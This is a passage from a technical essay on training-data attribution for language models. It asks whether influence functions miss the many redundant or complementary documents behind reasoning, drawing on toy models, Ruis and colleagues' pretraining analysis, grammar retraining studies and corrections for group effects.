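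Yu and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document and using a different loss, which keeps the gradient from shrinking when the model already predicts a token confidently. In one model trained with 50 documents per function and an equal number of distractors, these changes raised the plain dot product's result from 0.01 to 1.00. The method still scored each document separately, so at least in this case, it could find redundant documents without scoring them jointly.

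The invented functions have distinctive names, which may have made this easier. On a second task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects by their properties, no standard gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

### Examples that only work together

Redundant examples can replace each other, whereas complementary examples together produce an effect that none produces alone. Solving a word problem, for instance, may take both arithmetic and an understanding of the question.

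A simple case is a model whose output is a × b. It learns a from the nine copies in group A and b from the nine copies in group B, so a and b each end up at 0.9. With neither group, a and b are both 0 and so is the output. Adding only group A raises a to 0.9, but the output stays at 0 because b is still 0. Adding only group B also leaves the output at 0. Adding both raises it to 0.81.

In the finished model, removing group A lowers the output by the full 0.81, because a falls to 0. Removing group B also lowers it by 0.81, and so does removing both. The two separate effects add up to 1.62, twice the output, so even perfectly measured group effects don't always sum to the effect of removing the groups together.

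Joint responsibility should hide training data less than redundancy does. If two groups of examples are both necessary, retraining without either one would show a large effect. Dividing the credit is difficult, though, because all of it could be assigned to either group.

The individual scores are still low. At a = b = 0.9, a small increase in a raises the output by 0.9 times as much, so each example in group A scores 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The scores are low because the examples within the group are redundant, not because a and b are multiplied. If each group had only one example, a and b would both be 0.5, and each example would score 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

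Complementarity matters more for methods that follow training. At a checkpoint where a and b are both 0, a small change in either one leaves the output at 0, so every example scores zero. If training used all of group B first and then all of group A, the output would rise only while the model learned from group A. Idealised TracIn, which credits each step with the change it produced, would give all the credit to group A.

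Examples can be complementary in less obvious ways. Heo and colleagues analyse a simple two-class classifier and find that two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label, but help more together than separately if their labels differ, because the classifier can then learn where to draw the boundary.

### A strong and a weak version

The claim that gradient-based methods miss the data behind reasoning could mean, in its strong version, that the methods return nothing relevant to reasoning. In its weak version, it means that they return relevant kinds of text but wrongly estimate how much groups of that text matter collectively.

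The nine copies alone support only the weak version. An analyst would find them, add up their scores and conclude that they account for 0.09 of a behaviour of 0.9, when they account for all of it. The strong version holds only if irrelevant examples outscore every member of the group. That is less likely in a large and varied group, because some members will probably score well above the average. If a few worked equations rank near the top, an analyst might guess that similar pages also matter.

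*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a paper about grammar, cites Ruis and colleagues in listing reasoning among the behaviours that researchers have successfully attributed with influence functions. This remark contradicts the strong version of the argument but adds no new evidence, since it only describes earlier work.

Sindlinger and colleagues found that sentences with the relevant grammatical property had higher average scores than other sentences in most of their tests, with exceptions for reflexives and negative polarity items. They also warn that leave-one-out effects can miss the effects of groups. Both points are compatible with the weak version. The first counts against the strong version for grammar, but reasoning could be different.

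The weak version matters most to someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability by deleting the training examples behind it, because that requires finding nearly all of them.

Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues ran into this difficulty while using EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity.

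Redundancy would produce this pattern, but it isn't the only explanation. According to Matlin and colleagues, the document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated outlier tokens. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text and selected about 2% of the tokens, in dense clusters of high scores. Penalising those tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, so token scores were useful where document scores had failed.

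### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would be false if removing a small set of documents destroyed a reasoning ability that survived the removal of other, similar documents. Low scores spread evenly over many documents are consistent with the premise but can't establish it, because if the argument is right, the scores don't show what a group of documents does. Retraining is better evidence, but as with facts, an ability may survive only because the filter missed some of its sources. Sindlinger and colleagues add that a model might put an ability together from more general parts, in which case no filter could isolate its sources.

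Standard influence scores satisfy premise 2 by construction, because they score a group by adding up its members' scores. A gradient-based method has to score groups differently to avoid the premise. Heo and colleagues propose a method that adds a correction for every pair of examples in a group. *GRASP* (2026) scores whole subsets with a method that allows for interactions, and argues that researchers should judge attribution by how well it predicts the results of retraining on different subsets. The argument therefore applies to the standard scores and doesn't show that gradients lack the necessary information.

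The best evidence against premise 3 would be summed scores that match the effects of removing whole groups of related examples. Removing random halves of the data is a much easier test, because it leaves about half of every large group in place, so a method could do well on it and still fail badly on whole groups. In the example of the nine copies, removing four lowers t by 0.067, and their scores add up to 0.04. The sum is off by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of ten when all nine are removed.

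Analysts can change the habit that premise 4 describes. They could average the scores over all the worked equations in a dataset and compare the result with the average for other text, as Sindlinger and colleagues did for grammar. Averaging many scores can reveal a difference too small to put any single example at the top of the ranking. But they have to choose in advance which kinds of text to compare, and an analyst who doesn't suspect that the model learned to solve equations from code may never average the scores for code.

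## Whether reasoning rests on many related examples

The argument's first premise is that a model learns a reasoning ability from many related examples, none of them necessary. The most detailed evidence comes from Ruis and colleagues, who used EK-FAC influence functions to compare the pretraining documents behind two models' reasoning with those behind their factual answers. Many of the top-ranked documents show how to do the task. This counts against the strong version of the argument, which is that the methods return nothing relevant to reasoning. The evidence that no document is necessary is much weaker, because nobody retrained the models without them.

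### The questions and the documents

The two models, from Cohere's Command R series, have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and learned from the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model's reasoning questions were 20 two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) * 7, and 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The larger model received the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose types of reasoning that each model got right at least 80% of the time. They chose factual questions so that each model got half right and half wrong.

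Scoring all the pretraining data would have taken too much computation, so Ruis and colleagues randomly sampled six documents from every training batch, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens. For each question, they scored every sampled document by its influence on the log-probability of the whole completion, including the worked steps. They then divided each score by the completion's negative log-probability so that they could compare long worked solutions with one-line facts.

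The completions came from models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but the document gradients and the curvature came from the same models before fine-tuning. The scores therefore don't measure the influence of the fine-tuning data, which may have taught the models how to lay out a step-by-step answer.

### Similar scores for questions of the same type

If a model applies one method to every slope question, the same documents should help with all of them. Ruis and colleagues checked this by correlating the two lists of 5 million scores for each pair of questions. With the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 for pairs of slope questions and 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. With the larger model, the average for factual pairs was 0.03.

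Slope questions also look alike, so the researchers wrote control questions that resemble them but state the answer, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The scores for this control question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the scores for real slope questions.

They then made a stricter comparison. For each type of reasoning, they found the highest correlation between one of its questions and any comparison question of another kind. They counted how many of the 190 pairs within the type had a higher correlation than that:

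| Model | Type of reasoning | Pairs above the comparison | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Two-step sums | 84 (44%) | 0.96 |
| 7B | Slopes | 120 (63%) | 0.88 |
| 35B | Slopes | 138 (73%) | 0.96 |
| 35B | Linear equations | 34 (18%) | 0.95 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the correlations for linear equations mostly come from superficial similarities. They attribute most of the correlation in the other three cases to a shared procedure.

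Layout also matters. The scores for two slope completions that differed only in their numbers correlated at 0.89, while those for two others with the same answer but different line breaks correlated at 0.55. The correlation reached 0.63 for a pair of factual questions about the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly's larva. The researchers attributed this to both being short "what" questions with a short answer in quotation marks.

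These correlations are also less direct evidence about training data than they seem. Each score combines the query's gradient with a document's gradient, and the documents are the same for every query. Two queries with nearly identical gradients will therefore produce nearly identical scores for any set of documents, even documents that taught the model nothing about slopes. A high correlation mainly shows that the two completions depend on the model's parameters in the same way. We would expect this from a shared procedure, but also from shared phrases such as "change in y". The correlation doesn't show how many documents taught the procedure.

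### Procedures near the top, answers further down

The contents of the top-ranked documents are more informative. Before examining them, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the length of the document's gradient, so that documents with large gradients wouldn't crowd out the rest. They then looked for answers in the top 500 documents for each question and for slope procedures in the top 100:

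| Finding | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | None |
| Slope questions with a slope procedure in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The paper's 7.4% doesn't match its own count of two such questions out of 40, which is 5%, but both figures are far below the 55% for facts.

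Part of this gap exists because the sample contained few answers to the slope and equation questions. A model can't have copied the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) unless some page used those points. When the researchers searched a random part of the sample, they found answers outside the top 500 for only three steps of these questions.

Two-step sums are a better test because small sums are common. For 13 of the 20 sums, the researchers found documents that gave the result of at least one step but ranked below the top 500 for estimated influence. So the smaller model's training data often contained part of the answer.

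Some documents with partial answers ranked very high. In a wider search for the smaller model, 9 of the 43 documents that contained the result of a reasoning step were in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 that answered a factual question. About one in 5,000 would rank that high by chance. The wider search may have covered the top of the ranking more thoroughly than the rest, but the difference from chance is too large to ignore.

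A page with one worked sum usually shows how to do others, which may be why it ranks high. For example, a worksheet on the order of operations contains 5 − 3 = 2, the first step of (5 − 3) * 12. The worksheet ranked second for that question and was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums. By contrast, the top document for the Everest question, a list of trivia, was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions.

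The slope questions provide the clearest examples of procedural knowledge. One influential document is a JavaScript function that calculates the slope and equation of a line from two points. Another is a multiple-choice exercise whose correct answer is the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Both show how to find a slope without giving the answer to a particular question. The researchers searched by hand and found 7 different documents with slope code and 13 with slope equations. These appeared 38 times in the smaller model's top 100 lists and 51 times in the larger model's. Such documents would almost never appear in the top 100 out of 5 million if the scores were unrelated to reasoning, so the strong version of the argument is false for slopes.

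Only 8 different documents account for the larger model's 51 appearances, which may reflect the small sample rather than a narrow source. A trillion tokens is 400 times as much text as the sample, so at the same rate it would contain about 8,000 documents like the 20 found there. By this rough extrapolation, the model is very unlikely to have depended on any particular one of them.

For linear equations, the top documents have less to do with the method. Ruis and colleagues asked another language model to label the top 500 documents for each question. It used the label for unsolved linear equations 13,434 times and the label for maths that solves an equation for a variable 2,415 times. The documents were mostly about the right topic, but many didn't show how to solve an equation. The low count in the correlation test is consistent with this.

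Code was also overrepresented. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that programmers use, supplied 50 times its normal share of the top 50 documents for the smaller model's reasoning questions and 62 times for the larger model's. But code was just as prominent at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that make the completion less likely, and was prominent for control questions that need no reasoning. So code strongly affects how these models write such answers, but the rankings are weaker evidence that the models learned to reason from it.

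### Weaker influence from each document

If reasoning rests on many interchangeable documents, each one should have little influence. Ruis and colleagues added up the positive scores from the top of each ranking down. At every depth, the total was usually lower for reasoning questions than for factual ones. It also varied less from one reasoning question to another. The control questions had higher and more variable totals, so superficial features of the reasoning questions probably don't explain the difference.

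Low scores fit the first premise, since each of nine identical examples in the toy model had a low score because the others taught the same thing. But a document can also have a low score because it has little to do with the question, while the documents that mattered are missing from the sample. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed rare documents on which reasoning depends, but they consider this unlikely because the top documents were so relevant and because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are not rare subjects. This argument is convincing for arithmetic and a little less so for slopes, although pages that explain the slope formula did turn up in the sample.

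How influence is distributed within a ranking fits the premise less well. Within the top 500, scores fell roughly as a power of rank:

score ∝ rank^(−α)

A larger α means that influence is more concentrated in the top-ranked documents. For questions that the larger model answered correctly, α averaged 0.36 for reasoning and 0.32 for facts. At those values, the 500th document scores about 11% as much as the first for reasoning and 14% for facts. With the smaller model, the difference disappeared when the researchers included the questions it got wrong.

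This is the reverse of what they expected. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, so that facts draw on more documents than reasoning does. Noise is another possible explanation, since the top document for the slope question with the steepest ranking was about a lunar eclipse over an island in Kiribati in 1946. The difference in α is too small to count much against the idea that reasoning has many sources, but it does count against a neat contrast in which a model learns each fact from a few documents and each kind of reasoning from many.

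Spread-out influence is not specific to reasoning. Grosse and colleagues reported in 2023 that influence was spread over many passages for typical behaviour of language models. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, but no handful of passages accounted for the behaviour.

They also found that the most influential passages were more abstractly related to the query in larger models, as with the reply about being shut down. This abstraction had limits, since a passage's influence fell almost to zero when the order of its key phrases was reversed.

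Model size also mattered in Ruis and colleagues' experiment. For the 36 questions that both models answered, the average correlation between the smaller and larger models' scores was 0.02, although both models had the same training data. The researchers take this to mean that the two models rely on very different documents. It could also mean that much of each score is noise specific to one model. Either way, documents that rank high for a small model may not be the ones behind a larger model's reasoning.

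Like Grosse and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues calculated influence only through the feed-forward layers and ignored changes to attention. They found that changing the numbers in a slope question barely affected the influence scores, and they suggest that the attention layers may determine which numbers the model writes. If so, the method could find documents that taught the model to write out the slope formula but miss the ones that taught it to put in the right numbers.

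### What happened when they removed documents

Ruis and colleagues did run retraining tests, but only on fine-tuning data. In one, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading comprehension dataset whose questions can involve counting, adding or subtracting. In another, they used 10,000 examples from RACE, which has multiple-choice questions about passages. They scored each example by its influence on 50 test questions, removed the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining examples. They repeated this five times for each number of examples removed.

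The table shows the average accuracy on those 50 questions for the smallest and largest removals. TracIn used only the final checkpoint, so here it is equivalent to the plain dot product.

| Dataset | Examples removed | Random choice | TracIn's choice | EK-FAC's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| DROP | 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE | 1,000 | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| RACE | 2,500 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

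Removing the examples EK-FAC selected always lowered accuracy more than removing random examples. It also lowered accuracy more than removing those TracIn selected, except on DROP at 1,000 examples (50% against 49%). The differences between the two methods were often no larger than the variation between runs.

A third test used GPT2-small, a much smaller model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 22.15 after the researchers removed 300 documents chosen at random, 22.45 after they removed 300 chosen with TracIn, and 23.05 after they removed 300 chosen with EK-FAC. The gap between TracIn and EK-FAC was clearer here, perhaps because the model made three passes over the data instead of one. Ruis and colleagues suggest that curvature matters more as training goes on.

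So influence scores can be used to find examples whose removal lowers accuracy, even though the formula estimates changes in log-probability. That makes the pretraining rankings more credible. But the test doesn't show that the slope pages caused the models to solve slope problems. Fine-tuning on a few thousand similar exercises is very different from pretraining, where the relevant documents are a tiny share of the data and many others could replace them. The researchers would have liked to repeat the test on pretraining data but called this "incredibly computationally expensive".

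The results on DROP also fit the idea that no small set of examples is essential. Removing a quarter of the data, chosen for its high influence, still left the model with 38% accuracy. However, the model started from a pretrained version that may already have been able to answer some of the questions.

### Choosing data that improves reasoning

Another way to test the scores is to use them to choose training data and see whether the model reasons better. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Infra, which applies EK-FAC influence functions to fine-tuning data. The query is the average log-probability of 100 correct answers rather than of a single answer, which should give more weight to examples that help with a whole kind of problem.

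In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on about 17,000 maths and coding problems with long worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On average, hard maths problems had higher attribution scores than easy ones for both maths and coding performance. For coding performance, easy coding problems scored higher than hard ones.

They then replaced easy maths problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones, keeping the total the same, and retrained the model. They also tried the opposite change. These are the percentages of test problems the models solved, where AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH500 is a set of 500 maths problems and LiveCodeBench tests coding:

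| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| Harder maths, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Easier maths, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |

Accuracy doubled on AIME 2024, but this was a gain of only three problems out of 30. The opposite change also improved both AIME results slightly, although it was supposed to make the model worse. With a 14-billion-parameter model, both changes raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 13.3% to 23.3%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from chance or from the new problems themselves. Kou and colleagues didn't test a version with randomly chosen replacements, which would have helped separate these explanations.

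The experiment also tests average scores, because the researchers chose the new problems by difficulty instead of by individual score. Averaging is sensible if reasoning depends a little on each of many examples, since errors in individual scores partly cancel out. The individual rankings were only moderately stable. When the query used 50 correct answers instead of 100, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.70 for maths and 0.60 for code.

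A second experiment tested a pattern found in many of the worked solutions, in which DeepSeek-R1 reaches a correct answer and then looks for another way to solve the problem. The influence scores indicated that this helped, although many researchers regard it as wasted effort. Kou and colleagues had another model cut these passages from the training data, then fine-tuned again. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. Both changes are in the direction the scores predicted for this large group of related passages. But the cuts also made the solutions shorter, and Kou and colleagues did not test the effect of cutting the same amount of other text.

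LESS, a gradient-similarity method from 2024, also selects fine-tuning data, by comparing candidates with a few examples of the task the developer wants the model to improve on. In the later DATE-LM comparison on Wikipedia facts, removing LESS's top choices lowered accuracy more than removing BM25's, although LESS found far fewer of the examples that stated the facts. A method can therefore be useful for choosing influential data without reliably showing where the model's knowledge came from.

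The same is true of reasoning. Suppose 10,000 examples teach algebra and a developer can train on only 1,000. A method that finds any 1,000 of them will improve the model, even if it gives low scores to the other 9,000. Gains from selected data are evidence against the strong version of the argument, because a method that found nothing relevant would be unlikely to produce them consistently. They provide little evidence for or against the weak version, which concerns the total effect of all 10,000.

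Selected data can also improve test results without teaching reasoning. Kou and colleagues found that the most influential tokens in maths solutions included many words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In coding solutions, they were mostly headings and syntax. These tokens may help a model organise its work, or they may only teach it the style of a successful answer. Ruis and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning mainly enhances abilities a model already has. If that is right, the examples that improve test results may not be the ones that first taught the model algebra.

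### Grammar learned from scattered sentences

No published experiment in this line of work has retrained a large model without the pretraining documents behind a reasoning ability. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, from October 2026, comes closest by testing grammar in models small enough to retrain many times. Choosing the right form of a word is simpler than solving an equation, but models can also learn it from sentences that don't contain the construction being tested.

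The researchers trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, using pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. The experiment had four steps:

1. Use EK-FAC to score each training sentence by how much it strengthens the model's preference for the correct versions.
2. Set aside the sentences that directly contain the phenomenon.
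3. Remove the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that are left, about 2.5% of the training data.
4. Train the model again from scratch and test it on pairs that played no part in the scoring.

For comparison, they also removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. In all, they retrained 270 models.

One phenomenon is the choice between "themselves" and "herself" when the subject contains a relative clause, as in "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves". A high-scoring training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It shows a reflexive agreeing with its subject but has no relative clause, so it counts as indirect evidence.

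Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Here are the average accuracies for some of the phenomena, where guessing would give 50%:

| Example, with the wrong version second | All data | Without random sentences | Without high-scoring sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
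| This goose isn't / weren't bothering Edward | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Carl cures those / that horses | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| The reflexive after a relative clause, as above | 59.1% | 62.1% | 33.6% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on each of the others by a median of 0.3. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest usually had little effect. Sentences with high attribution scores shared only slightly more words with the test pairs than random sentences did, but they were several times as likely to share part of the grammatical structure.

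This is good evidence that scores for single examples can find scattered, indirect sources of a generalisation. It goes further than Sindlinger and colleagues' results on grammar, where a training sentence counted as a hit only if it contained the phenomenon itself. This experiment should have failed if the strong version of the argument held for every ability learned from scattered evidence.

The largest drops are harder to interpret. A model that had never learned a rule should score about 50%, but accuracy fell well below that for several phenomena, and to 6.3% for one, which means the retrained model consistently preferred the wrong sentence. Removing the sentences that favour the correct version leaves those that favour the incorrect one, so the model may have learned the opposite preference from the remaining data. The researchers acknowledge that, for phenomena the model hadn't learned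 well, the removal may have shifted its preferences only for the sentence patterns in the test.

The phenomena that the models had learned well are more relevant to the first premise. When trained on all the data, the models scored above 90% on five of them. Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy on these five by only 3 to 12 points more than removing random ones did. So even 60,000 of the most influential indirect sentences weren't essential for most of what the models knew. This is consistent with redundancy, but the sentences that directly contain each phenomenon were still in the data and may have been enough.

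For two of these phenomena, the researchers also removed only the top 20,000 sentences. For "those horses", the extra loss was 5.4 points, compared with 8.6 for all 60,000. For one type of subject-verb agreement, it was 1.9 points, compared with 3.2. The useful evidence therefore extended beyond the top 20,000 sentences into the next 40,000.

The first premise has stronger support for grammar than for reasoning, because no one has yet done the equivalent retraining for reasoning. Even for grammar, the experiment removed only sentences with high scores, so it can't show how many useful sentences scored low because the model could learn the same thing from others. The researchers also warn that influence functions may miss groups of examples whose effect appears only when the whole group is removed.

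## Whether single scores add up to group effects

Adding up the influence scores of a group of examples usually underestimates the effect of removing the whole group. This supports the argument's third premise, that the sum misstates the effect of related examples. But in simple classifiers the sums often rank groups nearly correctly, so they can show which group matters most even when they badly misstate the size of its effect.

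### Right order, wrong size

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared summed scores with the results of retraining. It used logistic regression on five datasets, for tasks such as filtering spam and predicting whether patients would return to hospital. It tested 1,700 groups per dataset, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples.

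They designed most of these groups to be hard for the method. Some contained examples with similar features or gradients, and others contained examples that all strongly influenced the same test example.

The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 in every comparison, which surprised the researchers. The sums usually had the right sign but were too small, sometimes by a large factor. However, they didn't consistently underestimate the change when removing a group lowered the loss on a test example.

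Some of this agreement may reflect group size. The largest groups were 100 times as big as the smallest, and bigger groups tend to have both larger summed scores and larger effects. But size can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Koh and colleagues used 392,702 pairs of sentences from MultiNLI, a dataset written by crowdworkers, and treated each worker's examples as a group. The number of examples in a group did not predict its influence, yet the rank correlation between summed scores and actual effects was still 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

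The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which takes some reasoning. The model was again a logistic regression on a simple numerical summary of the words, and it got only about half the answers right. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a language model learns to reason.

### Why the sums are too small

The sums are too small because the Hessian still includes the curvature of the removed data, which also makes the estimate for removing a single example too small. A Newton step corrects for this by approximating the loss on the remaining data with a quadratic and moving to its minimum.

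Let g be the sum of the group's gradients, H the Hessian of the total training loss, and H_G the part of H that comes from the group. The two estimates of the group effect are then:

- Summed scores: −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g
- Newton step: −∇fᵀ (H − H_G)⁻¹ g

In the toy model with nine copies of one example, H is 10, and the copies contribute 9 of it. Their gradients add up to −0.9. Adding the single scores amounts to dividing 0.9 by 10, which gives 0.09. The Newton step removes the copies' share of H, so it divides 0.9 by 1 and gives the true effect, 0.9. It is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

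Koh and colleagues found that it was also surprisingly accurate on real data. It closely matched the results of retraining on most of the datasets they tried, with a larger error on the dataset of hospital patients. So most of the error in the sums came from using the old Hessian, and only a little from higher-order features of the loss.

For a group made up of copies of one example, the correction is a single factor:

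Newton estimate = (sum of scores) / (1 − r)

Here r is the removed copies' share of the curvature in the example's direction. Removing four of the nine copies gives r = 0.4, so the true effect is 1.67 times the sum. Removing all nine gives r = 0.9, so the true effect is 10 times the sum.

Dividing by a number between 0 and 1 always makes the estimate bigger, which explains the underestimate. If r is about the same for every group, all the sums are too small by a similar factor, so the ranking of the groups should hardly change. If one group supplies nearly all the curvature in its direction and another supplies little, the ranking can be badly wrong. Koh and colleagues built artificial data with this property, and the correlation broke down.

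Unfortunately, a high r is just what we would expect when someone removes all the pages that teach an ability.

Koh and colleagues also proved that the factor for copies of one example is at most 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction and λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps parameters small. In the toy model this limit is 1 + 9/1 = 10, which the nine copies reach. In the real datasets the penalty was so weak that the limit allowed far larger errors than the experiments showed. The theory therefore explains why the sums are too small but not why the ranking was so good. Koh and colleagues left open whether the same pattern holds for neural networks.

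When a group contains different kinds of examples, the sum of their scores can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the behaviour is t − s, where nine copies teach t and one separate example teaches s. The fit gives t = 0.9 and s = 0.5, so the behaviour is 0.4. Removing all ten examples brings it down to 0, so the group raised it by 0.4. But the scores add up to 9 × 0.01 − 0.25 = −0.16, which would mean the group lowered it. The nine copies have the larger combined effect, but each has a very small score because the other eight teach the same thing.

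The Newton step also gets this right, but it takes more computation because it needs a new inverse for every group, whereas the ordinary sums can all use the same one.

### The top scores and the most influential group

Removing the two training examples with the highest individual scores can change a behaviour less than removing another pair, even when there are only three examples.

Let the behaviour be t + 0.5s. Examples A and B are identical and teach t, while example C teaches s. The fit gives t = 0.667 and s = 0.5:

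| Examples removed | Sum of scores | Actual drop in the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| A | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| C and A | 0.236 | 0.417 |
| A and B | 0.222 | 0.667 |

C has the highest score and A and B tie for second, so the top two are C and either A or B. But removing A and B together has a much larger effect than removing either of those pairs. More accurate scores wouldn't help, because the true leave-one-out effects put the examples in the same order.

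Choosing one example at a time and refitting after each choice doesn't help either. This greedy procedure would remove C first, because that has the largest effect, and then A or B, which gives the same wrong pair. The value of removing A becomes clear only once B is gone. Checking every pair would work here, but 3.1 billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

Redundancy causes a different problem when a developer is choosing data to add. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that leave-one-out effects can miss group effects, based partly on *When do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2026). That paper studies how well a developer can choose a small training set by picking the examples with the highest individual values. It assumes that those values are exact, so any failure comes from scoring examples separately.

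Their main example is a classifier that needs at least one training example of each kind of input. A small version has four kinds, with three identical examples of each. Learning the first kind is worth 1, and learning each of the others is worth 0.9. As in Bai and Zhi's model, every leave-one-out effect is zero, so ranking the examples by these effects gives a random order.

Shapley values, a common alternative, average how much an example adds over every order in which the examples could be added. This splits the worth of each kind equally among its three examples, so each example of the first kind scores 0.33 and each of the others scores 0.30. A developer who picks the top three gets three examples of the first kind, which together are worth 1. One example from each of three kinds, including the first, would be worth 2.8.

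Greedy selection works well in this case because once it has picked one example of a kind, the copies add nothing. Patel and colleagues rely on a standard result that greedy selection gets at least 63% of the best possible value when each example adds less as the training set grows. But they show that this condition can fail in very simple learning problems, where examples near a decision boundary are much more useful together than separately. In some of these problems, no selection method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value.

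The paper recommends removing duplicates, making sure the data covers all the relevant kinds of input, and only then selecting by score. This is sensible for assembling a training set but less useful for attribution, where the duplicates are part of what needs explaining.

### Adding a term for each pair

One way to correct the summed scores without computing a new inverse is to account for interactions between training examples. The standard formula assumes that the query's loss changes linearly as the parameters move. Heo and colleagues add the correction by allowing the loss to curve.

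Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ), where H is now the Hessian of the average loss. Dividing uᵢ by N gives the estimated shift in the parameters when example i is removed from N training examples. For a query loss f with Hessian H_f, the predicted rise in loss when the group leaves is

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ

The first part is the sum of the single scores. The second has a term for every pair of examples in the group, including each example paired with itself. If the query's loss curves upwards, a pair's term is positive when the two examples shift the parameters in similar directions and negative when the shifts oppose each other.

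Heo and colleagues tested the formula by removing groups of similar examples and retraining from scratch. For each of six combinations of dataset and model, they compared the predicted and actual changes in average test loss. The datasets covered digits, clothing, everyday objects, concrete strength and Parkinson's disease symptoms, and the models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network.

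The rank correlation for the ordinary sums ranged from strong on the digits to nearly zero on the hardest combinations. These results are much worse than in the 2019 experiments, and they suggest that Koh and colleagues' good rankings don't carry over reliably to neural networks and groups of very similar examples. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as the ordinary sums. The pairwise correction gave the highest correlation in all six cases, with a gain of up to 0.67.

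However, the correction doesn't fix the error in the nine-copies example. It allows for the curvature of the query's loss but still uses the old estimate of how far the parameters move. If the behaviour is t itself, there is no curvature and the correction is zero. If the query's loss is ½(t − 1)², removing all nine copies raises it from 0.005 to 0.5. Here is how the estimates compare:

| Method | Predicted rise in the query's loss |
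|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.009 |
| Sum plus pairwise terms | 0.013 |
| Newton step for the parameters, plus the query's curvature | 0.495 |
| Actual rise | 0.495 |

So the large gains in the experiments probably come instead from the curvature of the test loss, which the pairwise terms take into account. A well-trained model is often close to a minimum of the average test loss, where the slope is small and curvature determines most of the change. The same may be true when a language model is already confident of a correct answer, but we couldn't tell from the curvature how far the parameters would move if all the relevant training data were removed.

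An earlier method, proposed by Basu and colleagues in 2020, addresses the movement of the parameters instead. As Heo and colleagues describe it, the method expands the best parameters to second order in the weight on the group. For the nine copies, an expansion of this kind improves the estimate of t's fall from 0.09 to 0.171, still far from the correct value of 0.9. Getting from 0.09 to 0.9 takes a factor of 10, which is the sum of the infinite series 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, and a second-order expansion keeps only the first two terms.

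It was also unstable in Heo and colleagues' tests, where adding it to their own method either barely changed the correlation or made it much worse. They explain that a neural network's best parameters may not change smoothly as the weight on the group changes, so a more detailed expansion can make the estimate worse. They also report that Basu and colleagues themselves saw poorer results with non-linear models.

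### Scoring lost information

Another approach asks how much less certain a model would be without a group of examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. The similarity of two inputs in this model is the dot product of the network's output gradients for them. The score for a group is its information loss:

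½ ln(variance without the group / variance with all the data)

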